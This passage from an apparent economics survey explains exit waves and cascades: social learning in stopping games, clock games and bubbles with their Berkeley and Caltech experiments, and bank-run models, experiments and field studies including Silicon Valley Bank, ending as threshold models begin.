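For a shopkeeper who doesn't yet know which kind of shop she has, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. Once closures begin, an owner without an order is indifferent between closing and staying, so watching the others is worth nothing to her. This balance depends on everyone having the same costs. If costs differ, owners with low costs gain from watching because the others leave first.

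Murto and Välimäki's model also covers a group whose members are all of the same type, like depositors in one bank. If the type is good, almost everyone stays forever. If it is bad, everyone eventually leaves, but later than they would have if they couldn't see one another. With a 10 percent monthly chance of good news for good types, the collapse comes on average nine or ten months after each would have left alone.

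In a later model, from Murto and Välimäki's *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information* (2013), each person gets a single private signal at the start about the best time to act. Almost everyone again acts too late, and at the same random moment, but people do better on average than they would in isolation. Those with the most extreme signals act first, and the rest learn from them.

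### When one round of departures is enough

In *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems* (2004), an earlier version of their 2007 article, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille reached a very different conclusion about large groups. In one of their examples, a fleet fishes the same water at night, and each skipper can see how many boats are still out but not what they have caught. Unlike the shopkeepers, a skipper can have such a bad first catch that she should go home immediately.

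In a large fleet, some skippers leave after the first catch, and more leave if the fishing is poor. The rest can tell from the share that left whether the fishing is poor, and they go home in the next round only if it is. Chance has almost no effect on the outcome, and the only lasting mistake is that some skippers leave when the fishing is good.

Each skipper in a large fleet knows that she will learn one round later whether the water is good, so only very bad news would make her leave now. Suppose a round brings an average gain of 1 unit in good water and an average loss of 1 unit in poor water, and interest is 5 percent a round. A skipper who expected to learn nothing more would leave if she thought the water was less than 50 percent likely to be good. In a large fleet, she should leave only if she thinks the probability is below 4.5 percent.

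The two models differ mainly in how bad news arrives. In one, it comes in large pieces, so a few people have clear reasons to leave early, and the others learn what they need to know by watching them go. In Murto and Välimäki's model, the bad news is that good news fails to arrive, so everyone becomes pessimistic at the same slow pace and nobody has a clear reason to go first. Their model is therefore the better guide to dangers that people notice only gradually.

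Rosenberg and colleagues also found that two people in a bad situation both leave eventually, even though each one's staying encourages the other to stay. The longer one stays, the worse the other's private news has to be before she leaves, and at least one of them eventually needs overwhelming evidence. In a bad situation, that evidence accumulates. If the situation is good, there is some chance that neither ever leaves.

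### Rushes, and watching from outside

Outcomes other than the informative ones above are sometimes possible. In a 2023 talk, *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, Hauser, Murto and Välimäki let people choose when to act in the standard cascade model, which has signals of limited strength and a choice between two options. They found two very different equilibria.

In one equilibrium, somebody with the strongest kind of signal acts first, and everyone else immediately does the same, whatever their own signals. The rush reveals only the first person's signal, so nobody could learn anything more by holding back to watch, and nobody has a reason to wait. Murto and Välimäki's 2013 model also sometimes has equilibria in which everyone acts at once and ignores their signals. An observer who saw a whole group leave in an afternoon could therefore easily overestimate how much its members knew.

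In the other equilibrium, long quiet periods alternate with waves, and a large group eventually learns the truth, but only after a delay. Suppose the strongest signals are right 70 percent of the time. Someone who has one must be indifferent between acting now and waiting until the truth is known, so waiting must reduce the value of being right by 30 percent. If that value shrinks by 5 percent a month, the wait must average about eight and a half months. A person whose signal is right only 60 percent of the time gains from this, because waiting is worth as much to her as acting at once with a 70 percent signal. But she would do just as well in an immediate rush behind a 70 percent signal, where the group's poor use of information leads to mistakes instead of delay.

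The range of outcomes is even wider if people can act repeatedly. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) shows that equilibria then run from almost no learning to almost complete learning. In the equilibria with little learning, people don't act on their signals because doing so would make the others wait longer before acting on theirs.

It also matters whether people can come back. The shopkeepers can't reopen once they close, so the chance to learn from others makes them stay longer. If they could reopen, they would have a reason to close early and watch the street while others took the risk. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) gives a formula for a similar case, in which one player has just made n attempts and will give up for good if none succeeded. With the shopkeepers' numbers, a second player should make another attempt only if she thinks her project is at least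 25 percent likely to be good when n is 0, but at least 37 percent likely when n is 10. The threshold is higher when n is 10 because she can soon learn from what the first player does, which makes her own attempt worth less.

Exit waves can also occur when people work together. Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2023), in *Collective Progress*, model teams whose members jointly control how fast they search for discoveries. Each member stops once the team's current results have fallen far enough below its best so far, and several may stop at once. The order in which members leave is predictable, but the timing is random. Among the shopkeepers, neither the order nor the timing is predictable, and a closure affects the neighbours only through what it reveals. In a team, a departure can also change how fast the remaining members search, so they may have reason to follow even if they learn nothing from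 it.

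## Getting out before the others: clock games

In Murto and Välimäki's model, a shopkeeper who closed late paid extra rent, but her neighbours' closures cost her nothing. In an overpriced market, other investors' sales do cost an investor money, because the first few sellers get the high price and their selling lowers it for everyone else. Each investor wants to sell just before the crash, but she doesn't know when the others will sell or how many of them have noticed that the price is too high.

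### Why informed traders ride a bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed that a bubble can grow even among well-informed traders if they find out about it at different times. According to a standard argument, such traders should never let a bubble get going. Suppose everyone knows that it will burst by 1 June at the latest. Nobody will want to hold the asset on 31 May, so the bubble will burst that day instead. But then nobody will want to hold the asset on 30 May, and so on back to the present.

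In their model, a price grows at a rate g, above the interest rate r. Real improvements justify the growth until some random moment, after which the price keeps rising only because over-optimistic buyers keep buying. Informed traders notice the overpricing one after another over a period of length η, and none knows whether she noticed early or late. The bubble bursts when a share κ of them has sold or when it reaches a maximum size, whichever comes first.

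A trader who has noticed the bubble should stay in while

h × β < g − r,

where h is the hazard of a crash and β is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. The left side is her expected loss from staying a moment longer, and the right side is what she gains by it.

For example, suppose the price grows by 2 percent a period, the interest rate is zero, and there is a 1 percent chance (λ) each period that the true value stops growing. Traders notice that it has stopped at different times over the next 90 periods (η), and half of them (κ) must sell to burst the bubble. When a trader is about to sell, the hazard of a crash is λ ÷ (1 − e^(−λκη)), or about 2.8 percent a period. She sells once a crash would wipe out about 72 percent of the price, because the expected loss from waiting another period, 0.028 × 0.72, is then about equal to the 2 percent gain. The bubble bursts about 64 periods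 after the price passes the true value, when the price is about 3.6 times what the asset is worth.

By period 45, enough traders know about the bubble to burst it, but they don't know that enough others know. It takes until period 90 for half the traders to know that half of them know, and each further layer of knowledge takes another 45 periods. The argument about 1 June needs an unlimited number of these layers.

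If traders took 140 periods to notice instead of 90, the hazard would be just under 2 percent. The growth would then outweigh even the risk of losing the whole price. Too few traders would sell in time to burst the bubble, so it would last until something else ended it.

Unlucky timing can be costly in either direction. Abreu and Brunnermeier mention Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund and held internet stocks that he knew were overvalued. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The manager of the Tiger fund had refused to buy such stocks, and his fund closed because its returns couldn't keep up.

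News can burst a bubble even if it contains no information about the asset, because it gives traders a moment at which to sell together. In the model, only unexpected news has this effect. If traders sell after such news and the price holds, they learn that fewer people had noticed the bubble than they thought. They then buy back in, and the bubble is temporarily stronger. A sudden fall in the price can work in the same way, leading to either a full crash or a rebound.

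Some field evidence supports this account. Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu (2011) found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology stocks than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000, with hedge funds the most aggressive buyers. When prices turned in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals bought faster. The pattern fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, as Griffin et al. conclude, but trading records can't show whether the institutions thought the stocks were overpriced when they bought them. They might have changed their minds at about the same time.

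### A market with six traders and three places

Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008), in *Clock Games*, a paper published in 2010, turned this idea into a game for a small number of players. With the numbers from their main experiment, the rules are:

1. The price starts at 1 and grows by g = 2 percent a period.
2. In each period there is a chance λ = 1 percent that the true value stops growing. The price carries on regardless.
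3. Each of I = 6 traders gets a private signal that the price has passed the true value. It arrives at a random time within η = 90 periods of the event.
4. A trader can sell at any time, but only once, and can't buy back.
5. When K = 3 traders have sold, the market closes. The sellers keep the prices they sold at, and the other three get the true value.

Suppose the true value stops growing at period 100, when it is 7.2 units. A trader who sells at period 150 gets 19.5 units, unless three others sell before her, in which case she gets 7.2.

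The signal is never wrong, but a trader who gets hers at period 160 knows only that the true value stopped growing at some point in the previous 90 periods. In effect, each trader's signal starts a clock, and she doesn't know how far ahead or behind the other five clocks are.

### When sales are hidden

Suppose first that traders can't see each other sell, and that everyone plans to sell as soon as her signal arrives. A trader who has just received her signal could wait one more period and gain 2 percent. But there is about a 2.7 percent chance that a third rival sells in that period, which would close the market and lose her an average of 59 percent of the price. Her expected loss from waiting is therefore about 1.6 percent, which is less than the gain, so she should wait.

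If everyone waits the same number of periods, all the clocks shift together and the chance of being beaten is still 2.7 percent. But the price has moved further from the true value, so there is more to lose. After 23 periods, a trader who is beaten loses an average of 74 percent. The expected loss is now 2 percent, which just cancels the gain, and nobody can do better by selling earlier or later. In general, the wait is

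τ = (1 ÷ g) × ln(v ÷ (1 − g ÷ h)),

where h is the 2.7 percent hazard and v is the true value as a share of the price when the signal arrives. Here v is 41 percent, the average for cases where the trader is only just beaten.

The wait is the same whether the signal comes at period 100 or period 200. The true value is equally likely to stop growing in any period, so a late signal says no more than an early one about how long ago this happened. The price also grows by the same percentage throughout. (Very early signals are an exception, because the true value can't have stopped growing before the game began.)

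If signals arrive over 50 periods instead of 90, traders receive them closer together. The chance of being beaten in the next period rises to about 4.5 percent, and the wait falls to 5 periods. If everyone got the signal at the same moment, nobody would wait, since each trader would want to sell just before the rest. Traders also wait longer if there are more places for early sellers or fewer rivals.

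### When sales are visible

Now suppose everyone can see each sale. Before the first one, a trader might know that the price is too high without knowing whether anyone else does. In the model nobody sells before getting a signal, so the first sale shows all five remaining traders that the price has passed the true value, and each knows that the others have seen it too. Only two of them can still sell at the high price. If they all planned to wait ten periods, any of them could do better by selling after nine, and the same is true of any other delay. So they all sell immediately, and chance decides which two get the high price.

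This also changes the wait before the first sale. A trader now has to worry about the first of her rivals selling, not the third, which has about a 6.8 percent chance of happening each period. But if a rival goes first, she still has a 40 percent chance of getting one of the other places. Brunnermeier and Morgan's table gives a wait of 14 periods, although the trade-off they describe gives about 18 with these numbers.

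Whether traders can see each other's sales matters far more in a large market. If the number of traders grows while half of them can still get out, the wait with hidden sales falls only to about 19 or 20 periods, the same as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. With visible sales, the wait falls to zero because someone is almost certain to make the first sale in the next instant.

### What the students did

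Brunnermeier and Morgan tested the game on 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in 16 sessions. Each session had two markets of six traders, and the experimenters reshuffled the traders after every round. A period lasted about half a second. Students sold by moving the mouse over a box, without clicking, because people in pilot sessions had listened for one another's clicks. Most sessions had 45 rounds, and the averages below come from round 21 onward.

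| | Hidden sales, 90-period window | Hidden sales, 50-period window | Visible sales, 90-period window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| First seller's wait, predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 |
| First seller's wait, observed | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Gap between first and second sale, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between first and second sale, observed | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sale, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
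| Gap between second and third sale, observed | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Sales bunched together more when people could see them. With the same 90-period window, the second sale came nearly 12 seconds after the first when sales were hidden and about 2 seconds after when they were visible. The third followed in less than a second. People also waited less when their signals were closer together, as the model predicts.

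The first sellers sold much too early. They also waited about as long when sales were visible as when they were hidden, although the predicted waits differ by nine periods. But first sellers don't represent everyone else, because the least patient people tend to sell first, and the market often closed before the most patient could sell. After correcting for this, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimated an average wait of 17 periods with the 90-period window and 11 with the 50-period window. The second estimate is longer than predicted, and both are imprecise.

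Other behaviour didn't fit the model at all. In more than a tenth of the rounds with a 90-period window, three people had sold before the price passed the true value. The longer the price had been rising before it passed the true value, the sooner people sold after their signals. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some people had a target price and sold when the price reached it.

### Haste in live play

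In a California Institute of Technology doctoral thesis, *Three Experimental Studies of Reward and Decision Making*, Kang (2010) pointed out a flaw in the Berkeley design. The software grouped people by how quickly they logged in for each round, so the fastest may have met the same rivals repeatedly. Someone whose rivals sell too early has good reason to sell early too.

Kang therefore had each of 63 participants play against five computer rivals, which always waited the predicted time, though participants didn't know this. With a faster-growing price and a 60-period window, the predicted wait was 21 periods. Each person played 50 rounds live. In another 50, they learned at the start when their signal would arrive and committed to a selling time. A rational player would wait equally long in both sets of rounds.

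People waited about three periods less in live rounds. The difference shrank with practice but didn't disappear. When people committed in advance, Kang could see every planned wait, including those the market's closing would have cut short. The planned waits averaged 19 periods, with a median of 17, so people came fairly close to the prediction when they didn't have to watch the price climb.

People again waited less after late signals. Part of this may be rational. Someone who gets a signal very early knows that few others can have had theirs yet, and in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model such traders wait longer. But this reasoning would apply only to roughly the first 30 periods of Kang's game, and the average signal came at period 68. Kang found the same pattern in the Berkeley data.

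The difference between live and committed play may come from anxiety. Kang, Ray and Camerer (2010), in *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, report that a model in which anxiety grows after the signal arrives can reproduce both the short waits and this difference. Kang and Camerer (2018), in *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*, measured anxiety through changes in skin conductance and found that anxiety was associated with shorter waits.

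This association doesn't prove that anxiety made people sell. Live play also leaves less time to think, and some people may just want the suspense to end. An ordinary dislike of risk is a less likely explanation, since the same people faced the same risks in both kinds of round. Nobody in Kang's live rounds could see a rival sell, so people can hurry to sell without seeing others do so.

### Learning or racing

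When sales are visible, the first sale affects the other traders in two ways. It gives them information about the price (an information externality) and takes one of the places (a payoff externality). The Berkeley experiment made both effects visible at once, so its results can't show directly how much each contributed to the bunching.

The model gives a partial answer. If the first seller has waited 14 periods, on average only about one of the other five traders has received a signal. The other four learn from the sale that the price is too high, but that alone is no reason to sell immediately, because the price is still rising. If there were room for everyone to sell and the market stayed open, they should hold on. They sell at once only because room is limited and everyone now knows that selling has begun. In exit waves driven by information alone, such as the one among the shopkeepers,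 people would leave even if there were room for everyone.

A first sale was also weaker evidence in the laboratory than it is in the model. Brunnermeier and Morgan's estimates imply that about 29 percent of first sellers sold without waiting for a signal, some of them because the mouse had strayed into the box. A trader who saw one sale could reasonably have hesitated, which may explain why the second sale took 4 periods instead of 1. After the second sale, it was less likely that a slip of the mouse explained the selling, and only one place was left. Both would have made the remaining traders hurry, so the shorter gap before the third sale doesn't show whether they were learning or racing either. An experiment with visible sales and six places would show this, because any bunching would have to come from learning or plain imitation.

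Racing can also stop people from learning. Kendall (2016), in *Rational and Heuristic Driven Trading Panics in an Experimental Asset Market*, studied traders who can get better information by waiting but face a worse price if others trade first. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100 and its price is 50. A trader who thinks it is 70 percent likely to be worthless can sell now for an expected gain of 20. If she waits, she will find out for certain and sell only if it is worthless, for an expected gain of 35. But if two others with similar news sell first and push the price down to 15.5, her expected gain from waiting is only about 11. She should sell now if she thinks the others are more than 62 percent likely to sell before her when the asset is worthless. If everyone reasons this way, they all sell on their first piece of news, and the price never reflects what they could have learned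 by waiting.

Stock exchanges sometimes halt trading when prices fall sharply, partly to give investors time to think. In *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, Magnani and Munro tested such halts in a laboratory market where investors feared a future shortage of cash but gradually received news about the true situation. Halts could leave investors better off when the news was reliable, but could have perverse effects on trading when it was unreliable.

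## Bank runs: when each withdrawal raises the risk for those who stay

In clock games, traders race to sell an asset that is overpriced. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed why depositors can have the same reason to hurry even when their bank's loans are sound.

### A sound bank that can still fail

In their model, people don't know in advance when they will need their money. A bank lets them share that risk. It makes long-term investments and pays people who withdraw early more than their share of those investments would bring if cashed in at that point.

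Suppose 100 depositors each put 100 units in a bank, which lends it all out. Every 100 units of loans will repay 150 next year, but only 100 if the bank calls them in now. Anyone can withdraw 110 units now, and those who wait share whatever is left next year. Twenty-five depositors need cash urgently, and the other 75 can wait.

If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 2,750 units. The remaining 7,250 grow to 10,875, and each of the 75 gets 145. But every early withdrawal takes out more than the depositor put in, at the expense of those who wait. By Diamond and Dybvig's formula, after w withdrawals each of them gets

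1.5 × (10,000 − 110w) ÷ (100 − w),

or nothing once the money has run out.

| Withdrawals | Each remaining depositor gets | Cost to her of one more withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 145 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 135 | 0.6 |
| 70 | 115 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 90 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 15 | 15 |

A depositor who can wait should do so if she expects at most 72 others to withdraw, and should withdraw if she expects more. An expectation of calm or of a run is therefore self-fulfilling if everyone shares it. The bank pays in order of arrival, so in a full run the first 90 people get 110 units each, the next gets 100 and the last nine get nothing. Depositors get 100 units on average, and the bank has called in loans that would have repaid in full.

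Each withdrawal also makes a loss more likely for a depositor who doesn't know when the withdrawals will stop, even if she learns nothing new about the bank's loans. Suppose she thinks every total from the current one up to 99 is equally likely. Her chance of ending up with less than the 110 she could take now is 36 percent after 25 withdrawals, 54 percent after 50 and 77 percent after 65.

The model explains why a sound bank can suffer a run but does not predict when one will happen. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that depositors might start to expect a run because of a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, or even sunspots. Any event can have this effect if all depositors see it and believe the others will react to it.

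### When withdrawals also carry news

Everyone in that model knows the loans are good, but in Gu's (2011) *Herding and bank runs*, depositors have private signals about the bank's investments and decide when to withdraw after seeing what others did. Some of the runs in her model are efficient because they close the bank before its investments lose value, while in others the herd is misled.

Garriga and Gu (2012), in *Withdrawal History, Private Information, and Bank Runs*, work through a case with two depositors who act in turn. Each has a 60 percent chance of needing cash at once. The bank's investments have a 75 percent chance of succeeding, and each depositor has a signal about them with a precision of 0.9. The first depositor withdraws if she needs cash or gets a bad signal, and otherwise stays.

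If the first depositor stays, the second can infer that her signal was good. That cancels a bad signal of his own, so he stays too unless he needs cash. If she withdraws, he can't tell whether she had a bad signal or needed cash. Her withdrawal therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and lowers his estimate of the chance of success from 75 to 67 percent. He withdraws if his own signal is bad, which lowers the estimate further to 18 percent, and stays if it is good, which raises the estimate to 95 percent.

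In this example, there is a 19 percent chance that somebody who doesn't need cash withdraws. A quarter of those runs hit banks whose investments would have succeeded. Garriga and Gu find that the bank should tolerate these mistaken runs because the other three quarters save depositors from a larger loss. When signals carry no information, the best contract gives nobody a reason to run.

The bank in their example adjusts its payments so that one depositor's withdrawal barely harms the other. To see the information and payoff effects together, we can return to the bank with 100 depositors and suppose that its loans might be bad, in which case they will repay only 50 of every 100 units lent. If withdrawals stop at 25, a depositor should stay only if she is at least 64 percent confident that the loans are good. The confidence she needs rises to 72 percent if withdrawals stop at 50, 79 percent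 at 60 and 93 percent at 70.

Suppose she starts out 85 percent sure, and 60 people have withdrawn, 35 more than usual.

- If she knows they all left for reasons unrelated to the loans, she is still 85 percent sure. She needs 79 percent, so she stays.
- If she thinks the extra withdrawals are worth one bad signal of precision 0.7, but another bank has promised to make good what they cost, she is 71 percent sure and needs only 64. Again she stays.
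- If the withdrawals are bad news and nobody makes good the cost, she is 71 percent sure and needs 79, so she leaves.

When a depositor withdraws, the next one needs more confidence to stay, and the withdrawal may also make him less confident. In the earlier illustration of a rising loss, L grew on a fixed schedule, whereas here it grows because people withdraw.

A run can happen even when the bank's loans are good. If 40 people happen to need cash one week instead of 25, other depositors may wrongly assume that they have bad news about the bank. Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García (2013), in *Do Social Networks Prevent or Promote Bank Runs?*, trace this possibility to a 1988 model by Chari and Jagannathan. Depositors may also try to find out how much cash the bank has left. He and Manela (2012), in *Information Acquisition in Rumor Based Bank Runs*, show that this can expose a solvent bank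 to a run. Public information about solvency helps in their model partly because it gives depositors less reason to check the bank's cash.

### Runs in the laboratory

The 2013 experiment by Kiss and colleagues used banks with no bad loans. Each bank's three depositors were two students and a computer that always withdrew. The first two depositors to withdraw got 50 pesetas each, and a third to withdraw got the remaining 20. A student who stayed got 70 if the other student stayed too, and 30 otherwise. The depositors acted in turn, and each student knew their own place in line. Over 15 rounds, the experimenters varied who could see whose choices.

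In theory, there should be no runs if the second depositor can see what the first one did. A student who acts last should always stay, because she gets 70 instead of 50 if the other student stayed, and 30 instead of 20 if not. A student in second place who sees someone stay knows it was the other student, because the computer always withdraws, so he should stay and collect 70. A student in first place can therefore expect the other student to stay too, and should stay. A withdrawal in first place must then be the computer's, so the second depositor should ignore it. If the second depositor can't see the first, however, both students may withdraw because each expects the other to.

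In an experiment with 48 students, a run meant that at least one student withdrew. Runs occurred in 27 percent of cases when the second depositor could see the first depositor's choice and in 51 percent when they could not. Compared with seeing nothing, seeing the first depositor stay made second depositors about 24 percentage points less likely to withdraw, but seeing a withdrawal made them almost 30 points more likely to. When a computer went first and withdrew, letting the next person see the withdrawal made runs more common.

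In *Panic bank runs* (2017), Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia repeated the test with 156 participants and similar payoffs. All choices were visible, and a participant who was forced to withdraw replaced the computer. When asked what they would do if they were second in line, 58 percent said they would withdraw after seeing a withdrawal, and 5 percent said they would withdraw after seeing someone stay.

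The experimenters also asked 84 participants which type of depositor was more likely to have made a withdrawal in first position. Only 35 percent named the depositor who was forced to withdraw, and 48 percent thought both types were equally likely. When the experimenters combined the participants' decisions into all possible groups, the forced depositor made 73 percent of the first-position withdrawals.

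This mistake affects whether we should call the withdrawals panic. Given how the others behaved, staying after seeing a withdrawal would have earned about 57 units on average, against 50 for withdrawing. But a person who thought both explanations equally likely would have expected only about 48 from staying, so withdrawing made sense for her. Beliefs don't explain everything, though. People who blamed the forced depositor withdrew somewhat less often than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who especially dislike losses were more likely to withdraw.

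Some people withdrew even when staying was certain to pay more, including the 5 percent who saw someone stay and still took 50 units over a certain 70. In *Who runs first to the bank?*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2018) report more about what appear to be the same 156 people, and compare them with another 156 who couldn't see one another's choices. In the group with visible choices, 17 percent would withdraw in at least one situation where they were third to choose, although staying always paid more there. The figure rises to 22 percent with those who would withdraw when second to choose, after seeing someone stay. Confusion about the rules could account for some of this, since each person played only one practice round.

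Participants could also bid up to 20 units for an early place in line. They bid about 7 on average, whether or not choices were visible. When choices were visible, those who planned to stay if they came first bid more than those who planned to withdraw (7.5 units against 5.7). Apparently some people paid to be first so that others would see them stay.

Depositors at a real bank can't easily show others that they are keeping their money there. *Preventing (Panic) Bank Runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, 2022) describes an experiment by Kinateder and co-authors in which everyone could see withdrawals, but depositors had to pay a small fee to announce that they were staying. Many paid, and those who saw the announcements withdrew far less often.

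More information doesn't always calm depositors. In *On the dynamics and severity of bank runs*, Schotter and Yorulmazer (2009) had participants decide whether to leave a bank whose quality most of them didn't know. Participants were more willing to stay when they expected to learn more as the crisis developed, and runs were less severe when some participants were insiders who knew the bank's quality. By contrast, Garratt and Keister found frequent runs when some people might be forced to withdraw and everyone had several chances to withdraw, with a count of withdrawals after each. Neither condition alone led to frequent runs. The two results are compatible if people wait when they expect to learn about the bank but become alarmed when they can't tell a forced withdrawal from a chosen one.

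One way to remove the payoff effect is to show people withdrawals from another bank, which take no cash from their own. Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu did this in *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion*. Withdrawals at one bank led to withdrawals at another only when they were informative about the second bank's condition. The first bank's withdrawals did this by making people at the second expect others there to withdraw.

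### Who ran, and whom they had seen

Outside the laboratory, two neighbours who withdraw on the same afternoon may have influenced each other, or they may have read the same newspaper. In field studies, researchers try to distinguish influence from shared news by looking for patterns that the news alone wouldn't produce.

*Market Contagion* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2000) uses the records of a New York savings bank during the panics of 1854 and 1857. Many of its depositors were recent Irish immigrants, whose acquaintances came largely from the same part of Ireland and lived near them in New York. The whole city could hear the same news, so news alone shouldn't have made people from one Irish county run while similar people from another stayed. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that these social networks were the main determinant of who ran. This is good evidence that acquaintances influenced one another,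 but the influence could have come from a rumour rather than the sight of others withdrawing.

Kiss and colleagues (2018) report that Ó Gráda and White's 2003 study of the same two panics found a difference in who withdrew first. Poorer and less sophisticated depositors led the run in 1854, which spread by contagion. In 1857, when many banks' assets were losing value, wealthier and more sophisticated depositors went first.

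*Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) uses records of individual withdrawals from an Indian bank that suffered a run after a neighbouring bank failed. The data include where depositors lived and who had introduced them to the bank. Depositors were more likely to run if others in their network had already done so. This timing is better evidence that depositors influenced each other than similar behaviour among neighbours would be, because shared news should reach people whether or not their friends have withdrawn. It isn't conclusive, since friends may hear the same news and act on it at different speeds.

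*A Tale of Two Runs*, a later study by Iyer, Puri and Ryan, compares two shocks at a single Indian bank, one of which threatened its solvency more. Kiss and colleagues (2018) note that being uninsured, having a loan from the bank and level of education had different effects on who joined each run. If depositors were only copying one another, the cause of a run should have made little difference to who joined it, so some must have been responding to the bank's condition, or to something closely connected with it.

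Turkey's special finance houses, whose deposits were uninsured, suffered a run in 2001. Garriga and Gu cite Starr and Yilmaz's finding that withdrawals by holders of medium-sized accounts led to more withdrawals by holders of small ones. The small savers may have thought the medium-sized account holders were better informed, or they may have heard the same news later.

In March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, mostly without queueing. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used payments between banks to identify 22 US banks that suffered runs that month, though only a few failed. Large depositors drove the runs, and banks with weak finances were more likely to suffer them. But many equally weak banks escaped, and a disproportionate share of the banks that suffered runs were publicly traded. All depositors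 can see a falling share price, so it could help them coordinate on leaving. But a falling price is also news about the bank, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence of coordination.

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson and colleagues (2023) compared banks by how much people had discussed them on Twitter before the runs. Banks that had been discussed more lost more of their stock market value, even after the researchers accounted for uninsured deposits and losses on investments. The runs can't have caused this discussion, because it came before them. However, the much-discussed banks may have had unusually well-connected customers who would have spread the news some other way. Neither study can show what an individual depositor had seen others do before she withdrew.

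### Separating a push from a common shock

People or firms may leave a group together because each departure gives the others less reason to stay, because the same shock hits them all, or because similar ones tended to end up in the same group. Preventing one departure would prevent others only in the first case. Abbring and Yu (2026), in *Interdependent Hitting Times*, offer a way to separate these explanations when researchers have exit times from many groups.

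The main example is a declining shopping mall with two large stores, A and B, which draw customers for each other. Both can see how bad conditions are, and each will tolerate worse conditions while the other is open than after it has closed. Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers are worse, A would leave at 10 if B is open and at 6 if B has closed. B would leave at 12 if A is open and at 8 if A has closed. When conditions reach 10, A leaves, and B follows immediately because conditions are already past 8.

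If B were willing to stay alone until 11, it would leave some time after A. The stores therefore leave together when their dependence on each other is large relative to the differences between them. In the first case, both could also leave at any level between 8 and 10 if each expected the other to leave, much as depositors can run because they expect a run. Abbring and Yu assume that the stores stay as long as both can benefit from staying.

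Because conditions worsen continuously in the model, a common shock can't make two stores with different thresholds close at the same instant. If they do close together, one closure must have caused the other. This inference is less useful for banks, where a single announcement can frighten many different depositors at once. Abbring and Yu's general model allows sudden changes, but only ones that make staying more attractive. They have tested their method on simulated data, not on bank runs. Their stores also know everything relevant about each other, so they learn nothing from a closure, unlike Murto and Välimäki's shopkeepers. In a bank run, a withdrawal can both directly harm the depositors who stay and give them new information, and exit times alone may not show how much each effect contributed.

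### What insurance and suspension change

Full deposit insurance removes both reasons to withdraw when others do. If the bank with 100 depositors fails, those who stayed still get what the bank promised them, so they needn't worry about whether it will run out of cash or whether its loans are bad. Diamond and Dybvig show that if everyone trusts the guarantee and the normal number of withdrawals is known, nobody runs and the government never has to pay.

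Limited insurance weakens these reasons to withdraw but does not remove them. Suppose a depositor expects either the usual 25 withdrawals or a full run, and knows the loans are good. Without insurance, she should stay only if she thinks a run is less than 26 percent likely. The limit rises to 39 percent if insurance guarantees her 50 units, and to 66 percent if it guarantees 90. In laboratory experiments, insurance has made runs less common or less severe without ending them, roughly as we would expect from this arithmetic. Seeing others stay is also less reassuring when they are insured, since they may stay despite bad news.

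Deposit insurance also lets banks take bigger risks, because depositors who are safe whatever happens have no reason to monitor them. Diamond and Dybvig therefore expected that insurance would need to come with regulation. In their model, the bank has to pay each person before it knows how many will withdraw, while the government can tax people after they have withdrawn. *Communication Barriers in the Diamond-Dybvig Model* (1987) argues that whatever stops the bank from waiting for that information would also make this government insurance infeasible.

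If the bank's loans are good, it can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying after 40 withdrawals. Those who stay are then sure to get at least 140 units, so nobody who can wait has any reason to take 110, and the bank never has to suspend withdrawals.

Suspending payments stops working if the bank can't predict how many people will need cash. If 50 do, ten of them get nothing. A bank that foresees this may not want to stop paying, and depositors who realise that may run. Kiss and colleagues (2022) cite work by Ennis and Keister showing that suspension can fail for this reason when the bank can't commit to it in advance.

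Suspension also does little to stop withdrawals prompted by bad news. If the loans might be bad, a depositor who is less than about 68 percent sure they are good would still rather withdraw than be among the 60 left behind. She also knows that only 40 people can withdraw, so she has the same reason to hurry as a trader in a market with room for only a few early sellers.

A newer proposal gives frightened depositors an alternative to withdrawing. Kiss and colleagues (2022) adapted it from a model by Andolfatto and co-authors and tested it in their three-person bank. Depositors could move their money to a priority account, which paid slightly more than withdrawing, but later. People who could wait therefore had no reason to withdraw. They had no reason to use the account either, because leaving their money in place paid still more if the other person who could wait did not withdraw. About 10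 percent used it anyway. With the account available, withdrawals were less common whether or not people could see others' choices. People who saw a withdrawal were also more likely to attribute it, correctly, to the depositor who had to withdraw.

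## Threshold models of sudden collective change

In the bank with 100 depositors, anyone who can wait should withdraw once she expects more than 72 others to do so. The number is the same for all of them because they have the same stakes and information. In most groups, some people would leave after seeing one person go, and others only after nearly everyone has. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed that the exact mix of such people can matter more than how willing they are, on average, to leave.

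A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she does. Granovetter adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's models of segregation, in which people move out of a neighbourhood once enough others of their own colour have left. His main example is a riot, where each person's risk of arrest falls as more people join. He also mentions strikes, and audiences at boring lectures waiting for someone else to walk out.

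### One person's difference

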